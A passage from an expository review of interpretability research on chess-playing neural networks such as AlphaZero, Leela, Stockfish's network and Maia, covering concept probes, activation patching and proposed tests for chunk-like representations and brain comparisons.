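average of (**w**·**z** + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

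The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes every nonzero weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero, so the probe relies on a small fraction of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe passes its score through the logistic function.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this at many points in training. They scored the probes for numerical concepts with r²:

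r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 0.8.

A layer can't add information about the position, but it can make what the input already contains easier for a simple probe to read. To measure this, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input and on the network before training. For many concepts, both baselines scored low. The network's scores stayed low until around step 32,000 of a million training steps, then climbed quickly. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, reports that scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off.

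By the tenth layer, probes could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and were more accurate in deeper layers. This suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without the search.

Probes predicted other concepts poorly. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop scored low even at its best layer, and a few concepts scored near zero at every layer. Many of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on weights is partly responsible, because a board usually has more pawns than any other type of piece, and a probe that can use only a few activations will have trouble tracking them. Stockfish's score for threats was also hard to predict, although probes did well on specific threats such as a chance to capture the queen.

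McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict the network's own evaluation of a position from the concepts. The resulting weights are only correlations, but those on the pieces settled close to the values that beginners learn, such as five pawns for a rook. Material became important early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats gained most of their weight from about step 32,000. People learn in a similar order, starting with what the pieces are worth.

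AlphaZero's opening play developed quite differently from that of humans. AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Over five centuries of recorded games, human players went from overwhelmingly preferring to move the king's pawn two squares to choosing from a wider range of first moves. McGrath and colleagues note that this compares the history of a whole community with the training of one program, so the contrast may be weak evidence about how a single person learns.

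### The unexplained variance

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the probe's typical error is half the standard deviation of the scores. That is accurate enough to separate clearly winning positions from clearly losing ones, but not to rank two fairly equal positions. The part the probe misses may include whatever makes AlphaZero better than any human player, which is a fair objection to any claim that human concepts explain the network. But the probe and the formula can also cause errors, so the missing part isn't necessarily foreign to humans.

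McGrath and colleagues describe how a probe can understate what a network encodes. In their example, the network has one activation per square, which switches on when an enemy queen on that square can be captured. Together these activations contain all the information, but a probe penalized for each weight it uses may keep only the squares where queens are most often in danger. Its score will then wrongly suggest that the network encodes only part of the concept.

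McGrath and colleagues also found errors that came from the formula. Among the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off, the probe scored 12 much higher for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately, but AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them. They report that this was the first combination of concept and layer they examined, so they had not searched for a clear example.

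King safety is an even clearer case. Newer versions of Stockfish can evaluate positions with a small neural network instead of the old formulas. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared the two in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. A weighted sum of the old formulas explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. When they divided the explained variance among the concepts, king safety accounted for 0.086 of the old evaluation and only 0.019 of the network's.

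The low score may reflect a weakness in the formula rather than a failure of the network to account for king safety. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly better. The formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation of the attack was more realistic. They concluded that the network has found its own, better way of judging king safety, but they based this on inspecting examples. Grandmasters' ratings of the same positions would be a good test. If the conclusion is right, the network should agree with the ratings more closely than the formula does.

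A high score can also mislead. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's network without any positions in which only one side had a pair of bishops. They did the same for a pair of knights and for four other concepts, then played each retrained version against the normal one 9,000 times. Leaving out the bishop pair lowered the network's rating by 21.7 points on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, compared with 10.0 for the knight pair, even though probes had detected the two concepts in the normal network almost equally well. Across the six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe correlated with the loss in playing strength at 0.69, but with so few concepts that could be chance.

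### Do deeper layers become "alien"?

The most pessimistic view comes from Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its input is the position written as text, with a possible move at the end, which it processes in 18 layers. Lomasov and colleagues argue that the early layers represent chess much as people do, that the later layers drift towards "alien" representations, and that even the early resemblance depends on memorised patterns.

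One test for memorisation used Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Memorised openings are useless there, but an open file or a well-placed knight still matters. This is a good test because a probe for knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to dislodge) may be responding to other features that tend to appear in standard games, and Chess960 removes many of them.

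The standard positions came from a collection of 1,500 that experts had chosen and sorted by strategic theme, of which Lomasov and colleagues used six themes. For Chess960 they assembled 240 positions, 40 for each theme, and had players rated above 2200 annotate them. They then trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15:

- A concept vector is a direction with few non-zero weights that ranks positions with the concept above positions without it. The method comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which used it to find concepts to teach to grandmasters.
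- Logistic regression is the usual linear probe, which gives a yes-or-no answer for each position.
- The neural probe is a small network that reads the activations for the whole text. The other two probes read only the activation for the move at the end.

The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on standard chess, first on standard positions and then on Chess960.

| Concept | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Neural probe |
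|---|---|---|---|
| Centre control | 77.2% → 72.9% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 57.2% → 51.9% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% → 76.5% | 77.0% → 72.5% | 63.4% → 56.2% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% → 71.3% | 72.9% → 63.3% | 59.8% → 53.4% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% → 75.8% | 77.2% → 70.4% | 65.3% → 59.2% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% → 74.6% | 81.8% → 72.6% | 66.8% → 56.7% |
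| Knight outposts | 83.6% → 72.4% | 79.6% → 67.9% | 62.3% → 53.1% |

The paper's abstract describes a drop of 10–20%, but the 18 drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6, with only four reaching ten points. As a share of the original scores, they range from 2% to 15%. However, guessing would be right half the time, so the fall from 79.6% to 67.9% for knight outposts removes about 40% of the probe's advantage over guessing. The overall decline is probably real, since all 18 scores fell. The individual figures are imprecise, because a test on 40 positions with a concept and 40 without it has a margin of error of more than nine points either way.

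Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding. But the probes had also been trained only on standard chess, so the probes may have failed to generalise, rather than the network. Training new probes on Chess960 positions should help to separate these explanations. When the researchers did this, logistic regression scored even lower on all six concepts, and they suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network. A simpler explanation is that cross-validation left only about 32 positive examples to fit 1,024 weights. The neural probe scored higher on all six concepts after training on Chess960, which is consistent with the original probe having caused some of the drop.

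The contrast between memorised patterns and understanding also fits chess poorly. According to the leading theories of expertise, masters rely heavily on familiar patterns, and they remember a position less well when it is mirrored. A network that does somewhat worse on unfamiliar arrangements might therefore resemble a master. Lomasov and colleagues didn't measure how much worse players themselves recognise these concepts in Chess960, so their results can't show whether it does.

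A larger effect supports their claim about depth. On standard positions, concept vectors scored around 80–85% in the early layers, but by layer 15 most scored between 50% and 65%. AlphaZero had shown a similar drop for a few concepts. Probes for threats, material difference and "imbalance" (Stockfish's bonus for combinations such as two bishops) did best in an early layer and then much worse. McGrath and colleagues suggested that the network may use the information and then discard it, or may keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

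A linear probe's score for a concept can fall even when the network has not lost the information. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild the board from them. It was 99.7% accurate, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly everything about the position, including whether White still had a queen. Yet a linear probe got worse at reading that fact from the numbers as training went on.

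The choice of activation makes the decline in Lomasov and colleagues' study still harder to interpret. Two of the three probes read only the activation for the move. Late in the network, this activation has to encode an evaluation of the move, and facts about the board may be stored in the activations for other parts of the text. Early in the network, it encodes little more than the move itself, which in this study was the network's preferred move. If that move pushes the g-pawn, a probe could assign the position to "advancing the f, g and h pawns" from the move alone. Some of the high early scores may come from this shortcut. A baseline from an untrained network, like the one for AlphaZero, would have revealed it, but the paper doesn't include one. The neural probe's accuracy also declined with depth, which counts against this explanation, but it was so low to begin with that it could not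 fall much.

Lomasov and colleagues attribute the decline to a tension between playing well and representing the game as people do. A comparable decline appears in a network that had no reason to play well. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a transformer on random legal games of Othello, so it learned the rules of the game but no strategy. Zhang then extracted features with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder and looked for simple descriptions of the board that predicted when each feature was active. These descriptions worked almost perfectly for 58.1% of features in the first layer, but for only 1.8% in the sixth. Zhang attributes part of the gap to the hand-written descriptions, which lacked adequate terms for some of the features. The journal version of the AlphaZero study describes a similar limitation in its own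 concepts, which seem to cover mainly what the earlier layers do.

### Networks that imitate weaker and stronger players

If networks move away from human concepts as they get better at chess, those concepts should be easier to find in weaker networks. Researchers can check this with the Maia networks, which *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced. These networks predict the move a person would make, including mistakes, instead of the best move. Each was trained on games by players in a particular rating range and is best at predicting the moves of players near that range.

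*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines*, a 2026 study, applied concept probes to networks trained to imitate players of different strengths. For many concepts, decodability rose with the skill of the players a network imitated. A trade-off between strength and human concepts would predict the opposite, although this result does not cover play beyond the human range. The study also found that the decodability of simple concepts peaked in early layers, while complex concepts emerged later. Most of Lomasov and colleagues' six concepts describe where pawns and pieces stand or should go, so they may be simple ones that peak early. Other concepts might have shown a rise in decodability with depth.

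The link between skill and decodability doesn't hold everywhere. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. Probes on it suggested that an overall evaluation of the board varies with the rating, while concepts that shouldn't depend on skill stay the same. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) later probed Maia-2 for 172 yes-or-no concepts, including threats to particular pieces, at eleven rating levels. It measured the network's play on positions where it blunders at low ratings and plays the best move at high ones. Average probe accuracy was 96%, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by about 0.6 percentage points from one rating level to another.

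A probe may detect a threat to the queen just as well when Maia-2 imitates a beginner who leaves the queen undefended as when it imitates an expert who saves it. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%, which shows that the information is usable.

These results may be compatible. Maia-2 uses the same weights for everyone, so it may compute a threat whether or not the imitated player would notice it. A network that learned only from weak players might never pick up a concept those players ignore. The kind of concept probably matters too. Whether a piece is under attack is a fact about the board, but an overall evaluation is a judgement, and weak and strong players probably differ more in their judgements. Either way, researchers can't use probe accuracy alone to tell how good a player a network is imitating.

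*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) also provides some evidence about what the later layers do. Litman studied Maia-3, a newer eight-layer network that also takes a rating as input, by switching off its attention heads (the components that pass information between squares) one at a time and measuring how much each affected the network's score for a move. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for a knight fork increased by 0.88 layers. The shift was smaller for quiet moves and blunders. At higher ratings, the later layers therefore have more effect on how the network scores a tactic that club players can name. This doesn't prove that those layers represent the tactic as a fork, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers no longer use human chess concepts.

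### Where the labels come from

None of these studies took its labels from experiments on how players perceive a position. The labels came from formulas that Stockfish's programmers wrote to win games, functions that researchers wrote for features described in chess books, and a collection that experts had sorted by theme. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of Stockfish 8 was arbitrary, since engines and even versions of the same engine differ. They also acknowledge that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to Stockfish's.

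Such labels are therefore better for testing whether a network contains a concept than for testing whether it organises that concept as experts do. In Küchelmann and colleagues' sorting study, intermediate players grouped basic tactics almost exactly as experts did, so a network that encodes forks and pins shares that with nearly everyone past the beginner stage. A probe for "knight outpost" tests only whether the outpost is there, so it can't show whether the network treats the knight and the pawn that protects it as one unit, as a master who had stored them in a chunk would.

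The AlphaZero study included one judgement from an expert who hadn't seen the other results. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought that the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the main advantage of the version from step 64,000 was its understanding of king safety. His explanation fits the order in which the concepts gained weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluations. This is useful support for the names "material" and "king safety" because Kramnik wasn't applying Stockfish's formulas, but it is only one player's opinion of finished games.

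## How could one test a network for chunks and templates?

Probes for named concepts can't show whether a network groups pieces as masters do. Chunking and template theory suggest more direct tests, because they predict what should happen when a piece is missing, the board is random, the details of a familiar position vary or the player is weaker.

The four predictions below apply these ideas to a network's activations and together form a proposed test. No published study appears to have run the full test on a chess network, although researchers have tried parts of it in Go and on knight forks.

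### Removing pieces two at a time

Suppose a researcher has found a feature that is active when White's king has castled, and r is its activation. The researcher records r for a position, then again with one piece missing, with a second piece missing instead, and with both missing. The interaction between pieces a and b is

I(a,b) = r(full) − r(without a) − r(without b) + r(without both)

If the two pieces contribute separately, removing both lowers r by the sum of the two separate drops, and the interaction is zero. Chunking theory predicts larger interactions between pieces in the same chunk than between pieces in different chunks. These invented numbers show the arithmetic:

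| Board | Pawns on g2 and h2 (same chunk) | Knight on f3 and pawn on c4 (different chunks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full position | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Without the first piece | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Without the second piece | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Without both | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | 0.4 | 0 |

Removing the g2 pawn lowers the feature's activation by 0.6 and removing the h2 pawn lowers it by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by only 0.7, because the first loss has already broken the king's shelter. Removing the knight lowers it by 0.2 and removing the c4 pawn by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 0.5, the sum of their separate effects.

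Negative interactions should count too. If either pawn were enough to activate the feature, the four values might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, which gives −0.7. The test can also miss a chunk. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) describes CogAct, a program based on chunking theory in which a test for one element can retrieve a larger group. In chess, a pawn on g2 might be enough to retrieve the whole castled position. Removing the h2 pawn would then change nothing, and the interaction would be zero even though both pawns belong to the chunk.

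To find out which pieces people group, the researcher could use Gong and colleagues' method, this time with masters rebuilding the same positions several times. The researcher could then fit this formula to all the pairs:

size of I = β₀ + β₁ × (share of masters who group the pair) + β₂ × distance + β₃ × (same colour) + β₄ × (same kind) + β₅ × co-occurrence

β₁ should be positive. The test takes little compute. In a position with 25 pieces, the researcher can remove any of the 23 that aren't kings, so the network processes 277 boards: the original, 23 with one piece removed, and 253 with a pair removed.

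The other terms are controls. Pieces in a chunk usually stand close together, and a network might combine information from neighbouring squares regardless of which pieces are on them, so the comparison needs pairs that are equally far apart but that masters don't group. The pieces' colour and kind need controlling for because people who can't play chess also group pieces by them. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much interaction comes from the network's design alone.

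Co-occurrence is the most demanding control. If pawns stand on g2 in 60% of positions, on h2 in 70% and on both in 50%, they occur together 1.19 times as often as they would by chance (0.5 divided by 0.6 × 0.7). A simple model that uses only these ratios might predict the network's interactions as well as the masters' groupings do. But Bennett and Gobet define a chunk as a meaningful unit whose elements are strongly associated with each other, and people presumably learn many of those associations from seeing pieces together. A β₁ near zero would therefore mean that the masters' data did not improve the prediction beyond co-occurrence, but it would leave open whether the network has chunks.

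The researcher should also choose the feature before looking at the interactions, since searching thousands of features would produce a few good matches by chance. Alternatively, the researcher can put the whole activation into the formula in place of r and measure the length of the resulting vector.

### A similar experiment in Go

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, came closest to this test. They studied KataGo, a program that has beaten top human players, and measured how groups of stones affect its estimate of who will win. They converted White's probability of winning, p, into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and called this score v. For a group of stones S, the interaction was

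I(S) = sum over every subset T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Here v(T) is the score when the stones in T are kept and the rest of a chosen set of ten are removed, and |S| is the number of stones in S. Stones outside the ten stay in place. For two stones, I(S) is the same four-term sum as in the chess proposal, except that Zhou and colleagues also removed the other eight chosen stones. If the researcher leaves those eight on the board, the sum equals the total of I(S) over every group that contains both stones. The chess version can therefore detect a chunk of five pieces from any two of them, but it doesn't show how large the chunk is.

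Between 80% and 85% of the possible groups of stones had a negligible effect, so the network's score depended on relatively few groups. But many of those were large and specific to one position. Zhou and colleagues traced this to imbalances in the number of stones. Real games have about as many white stones as black, and when removals left one side with far more stones, the score levelled off. They corrected for this by subtracting the average score for boards with the same imbalance, which made the effects of the large groups much weaker.

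The same problem would be worse in chess, where removing a single piece can decide the game. Suppose White's log odds are 2 in the full position, and two unrelated pieces each contribute 3. The log odds are −1 with one piece removed and −4 with both removed, so the interaction is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0. Converted into probabilities, these scores are 0.88, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.02, and the interaction is 0.88 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.36. The conversion alone produces an effect nearly as large as that of the castled king in the invented example.

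Zhou and colleagues then marked 50 groups of stones with guidance from professional players and calculated how much each group helped White. Some results made sense to the players, such as a low value for a stone they considered a wasted move. Others confused them, such as when one group was worth +1.00 to White but another that shared two of its three stones was worth −1.15.

This is weak evidence that KataGo groups stones as professionals do. The players also co-wrote the paper, and they interpreted the scores after seeing them. Nobody had measured which stones the players perceived as units, so there was no independent prediction to test the network against.

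### Random boards

The second prediction is that interactions should shrink on random boards, just as masters' memory advantage nearly disappears there. The researcher needs to measure interactions relative to the effects of single pieces, because a barely active feature will show small interactions of every kind. In the invented example, the interaction of 0.4 is 36% of the sum of the two separate drops. If chunks are responsible, this percentage should also fall on random boards.

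Some networks play worse on unfamiliar boards. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to copy Stockfish's moves and left all positions with surplus pieces, such as three white queens, out of the training data. On ordinary positions, all its moves were legal and 56.3% matched Stockfish's first choice. On boards with surplus pieces, 97.2% were legal but only 30.5% matched. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal and 2.0% matched.

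Results on puzzles suggest that the network doesn't rely on familiar patterns to choose a move. Its first move was right 67.7% of the time on puzzles with surplus pieces or two bishops on the same colour of square, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. Puzzles usually have one clearly best move, while other positions may have several good ones, so part of the larger drop on those positions may reflect how Mészáros and colleagues scored the moves. They also tested only the moves the network played, so their results can't show whether its internal groupings had broken down.

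The method of generating random boards also matters. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) placed pieces at random and used fewer pawns, because pawn structures carry most of chess's familiar patterns. The resulting positions were mostly about tactics, so comparing them with ordinary positions would not separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of problem type. A better method would be to shuffle the pieces of a real position among the squares they already occupy, as Reingold and colleagues did in their study of visual span. The researcher would still have to reject impossible boards, such as those with a pawn on the first rank.

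### Templates and their slots

The third prediction is about templates. The castled position from the earlier example has a core of king, rook and three pawns, and a slot for White's dark-squared bishop. If a network has a template for this position, part of its activation should stay nearly the same wherever the bishop stands, while a probe can still recover the bishop's square.

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, describe a way to look for the stable part. They average a network's activations over all the inputs that contain some pattern, then keep the neurons that stay close to that average every time. They use "chunk" to mean a recurring state of the network, and they studied letter sequences and language models. Their method could find a stable code for the castled position, but that wouldn't show that the code works like a master's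 chunk.

A network could also pass this version of the test trivially. Many chess transformers keep a separate list of numbers for each square, so at the input, moving the bishop doesn't change the numbers for the pawns, and the bishop's location is easy to read. To avoid this, the researcher could try to read the bishop's location from only the numbers for the king's square, after layers that can combine information from different squares.

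According to template theory, players can fill slots quickly only after recognising the core, so disrupting the core should make the bishop harder to read from the king's square. For example, the researcher could move the rook and two of the pawns, then check whether the probe's accuracy falls. The probe's training data should include disrupted positions, or the probe might fail simply because they are new to it. If accuracy is the same with and without the core, the network is probably just copying the bishop's location.

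### Turning up the skill level

The fourth prediction is that all these effects should grow with skill. Maia-2 and Maia-3 are well suited to testing this, because they take the player's rating as an input. In Maia-2, as Jiao and colleagues explain, the rating changes how each layer looks up information from the rest of the board, so the network can process the same position differently for a beginner and an expert. Maia-3 mixes two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play:

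rating vector = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (5000 − rating) / 5000

The mixture is 86% weak at a rating of 700 and 50% weak at 2500. The researcher would run the interaction test at several ratings and see whether the gap between same-chunk and different-chunk pairs widens as the rating rises.

The gap has to widen relative to the network's other effects. Litman found that switching off attention heads had a larger total effect on a fork's score at higher ratings, so raw interactions may well grow for pairs of every kind. Maia was also trained mainly to predict people's moves, not to group pieces as they do. Raising the rating might therefore change how Maia chooses between moves without changing how it groups the pieces. The nearly constant accuracy of probes on Maia-2 makes this a real possibility.

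### A memory limit that networks don't have

Psychologists proposed chunks to explain how masters remember so much with a small short-term memory. CogAct has the same limit built in. Its short-term memory typically holds two to nine chunks of each type, such as visual or verbal, and new chunks push out the oldest. When the chunk it retrieves doesn't match the input, the program learns by adding a new branch of tests or by adding detail to the chunk.

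A feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once, has no such short-term memory. One version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares after every layer, or 49,152 in total, so it doesn't need to compress 25 pieces into a few groups to keep track of them.

Strong interactions within masters' chunks would support the claim that a network groups pieces as masters do, but would provide little evidence about whether it does so for the same reason. This is the main weakness of the analogy. The network would most likely show these interactions because those combinations of pieces help to predict good moves. If the interactions were absent, that would not weaken chunking theory as an account of people.

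Researchers could test how much the memory limit matters by imposing one on a network. They could train several versions that differ only in the width of one middle layer, which all information about the position has to pass through. If a shortage of memory produces chunks, the interactions within masters' groups should get stronger as the layer gets narrower. Pálsson and Björnsson's network, which compressed a position into 32 numbers, suggests that a narrow layer is feasible, although they trained it only to rebuild the board.

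Bennett and Gobet describe CogAct's series of tests as somewhat analogous to the hidden layers of a deep network, since both sort inputs by similarity. That comparison doesn't depend on short-term memory. But the resemblance is only loose, because CogAct starts with symbols and adds explicit branches as it learns, while a chess network adjusts a fixed set of weights.

### Does Leela use its representations of future moves?

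Even a clear pattern of interactions wouldn't show that the network uses its groupings to choose a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test this kind of claim. The paper examines whether Leela's network considers future moves when it runs without its usual search program.

They used a method called activation patching:

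1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the probability it gives the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that spoils the solution, and record the activations for the changed position.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activation for one square at one layer with the one from the changed position.
4. If the correct move becomes much less likely, that square held information the network needed.

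The small change had to alter Leela's preferred move while barely affecting a weaker network, so that the test would pick out something more sophisticated than rules of thumb. Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. There is no rook on h4 in the position Leela receives, but that square should still matter if the network looks ahead.

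In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

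This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers predicted which square would matter and then interfered with it. But they chose difficult puzzles that Leela solved, many involving sacrifices, and tested only one line of play at a time. They did not show that Leela compares several lines, as a search program does.

It is also unclear how different this is from recognising patterns. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when the king is on h8, then extend the pattern to more and more cases. In an online discussion, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, one of the study's researchers guessed that Leela was somewhere between matching simple patterns and using a fully general method of looking ahead. Holding and the defenders of chunking theory had disagreed about the same question in people.

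### Correct solutions that Leela discards

A network can also compute a solution, use it in part and still play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed Leela's activations at each layer into the part of the network that normally produces the final move, to see which move it would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, which they called "forgotten puzzles", an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't.

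Leela's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. A separate output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases.

Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To check, they used Stockfish's old formulas for king safety and threats to measure how each layer's preferred moves would change the position. The moves preferred by later layers did more to protect Leela's king and less to attack the opponent's. When the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

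The push did more than restore forgotten solutions. In a general set of puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it also led Leela to solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making Leela more aggressive helps in puzzles because their solutions are often aggressive. Random pushes worked less well, so the preference for safety is probably a cause of the forgetting, but the 71.7% may overstate how much of the forgetting it explains.

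The last layers improve play overall. In a tournament, the full network was rated 2268, while a version that stopped one layer earlier was rated only 1670. The training method wasn't at fault. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. The network seems to have learned a preference that is usually helpful and applied it in positions where it isn't.

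Leela's mistake partly resembles that of strong players whose eyes keep returning to a familiar solution while they look for a better one. In both cases, a habit that usually works gets in the way. But those players hadn't found the better move, whereas Leela had favoured it in an earlier layer. So a network's failure to play the move a chunk suggests is poor evidence that the chunk is missing.

### The head that looked like a fork detector

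The four-term formula has had one direct test in chess. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (Litman, 2026) applied it to knight forks of a king and queen in the smallest version of Maia-3, which was imitating players rated 2700. Here r was the score the network gave to the forking move. Litman compared the fork with the same knight move when it only gave check, only attacked the queen, or did neither.

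Litman also looked at when the move's score first became high. For 92% of forks this happened at the attention stage of layer 5, the sixth of eight layers, compared with 18% for the network's second-best move. It happened at the same stage in 70% of cases when the knight only gave check and 32% when it only attacked the queen, so the check accounted for much of the effect.

The interaction was close to zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 points at the end. This suggests that, at least until the last layer, the network adds the value of the check to the value of attacking the queen rather than treating the fork as a single unit. But the method could detect only information in a form that the network's output stage can read, so an earlier layer might represent the fork in another form.

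One attention head appeared to recognise forks. Switching it off lowered the fork's score by an average of 2.94 points, while no other head in that layer had an effect above 0.14. With the head off, the fork stopped being the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions. A researcher could easily have named it the fork detector without testing further.

A month later, Litman (2026), in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, tested the head on pawn forks. Switching it off changed their scores by only 0.10 on average, so the head was responding to something about knight moves. Further tests showed that it raised the scores of knight moves that made real threats and lowered those of moves that achieved nothing. Switching it off raised the score of bad, quiet knight moves by 0.78, compared with 0.27 for bad moves that attacked something. Litman renamed the head "knight move auditor".

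The new name fits the evidence better, but that evidence is partly circular. Litman defined a good move as the network's first choice and a bad move as one it ranked low. A head that raises a move's score helps make it the first choice, so some of the pattern would appear whatever the head's function. Ratings from a separate chess engine would avoid this problem. Litman also compares the head to masters' ability to dismiss bad moves quickly, but any network that plays well has to give bad moves low scores, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

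Litman's later study of how skill affects Maia-3 used a larger version of the network and got a different result. At higher ratings, the computation shifted towards deeper heads by 0.86 layers for the whole fork, which is more than the shifts for the check alone (0.40) and the attack on the queen alone (0.34) combined. This is some evidence that the larger network handles a fork as more than two separate threats, but it concerns where the computation happens rather than how much the two threats add to the move's score. Running the four-term test on the larger network at each rating would show whether forks become more like single units as the imitated player gets stronger.

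## How are expert brains and networks compared?

To test a network for chunks, researchers have to choose which pieces to remove and which feature to watch. Another approach is to compare how a network and a player's brain arrange a whole set of positions. This is difficult because a brain scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and no voxel corresponds to a particular unit in the network.

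Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing the distances between responses within each system. If masters' brains respond similarly to boards A and B but differently to board C, a network that organises chess as masters do should also place A near B and far from C, whatever numbers it uses to represent them.

### From four boards to one correlation

van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the procedure and its pitfalls. Applied to chess, it goes like this:

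1. Show the same boards to people and to the network, and record an activity pattern for each board. For a person, this might be the responses of 500 voxels in one brain region. For the network, it is the activation at one layer.
2. Within each system, measure the distance between the patterns for every pair of boards.
3. Put the distances in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Four boards give six distances, and 40 boards give 780.
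4. Correlate the distances in one table with those in the other.
5. Estimate how uncertain the correlation is, and how high it could have been given the noise in the data.

Here is an invented example with four boards.

| Pair of boards | Human distance | Human rank | Network distance | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| A and D | 0.9 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |
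| B and C | 0.7 | 4 | 0.7 | 5 |
| B and D | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C and D | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the distances. With n distances and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The ranks differ by one for four of the pairs and match for the other two, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Most of this correlation comes from both systems grouping A with B and C with D. If the researcher mistakenly swapped A with C and B with D in the network's data, the correlation would still be 0.83. Four boards can therefore show little more than that two systems make the same broad division.

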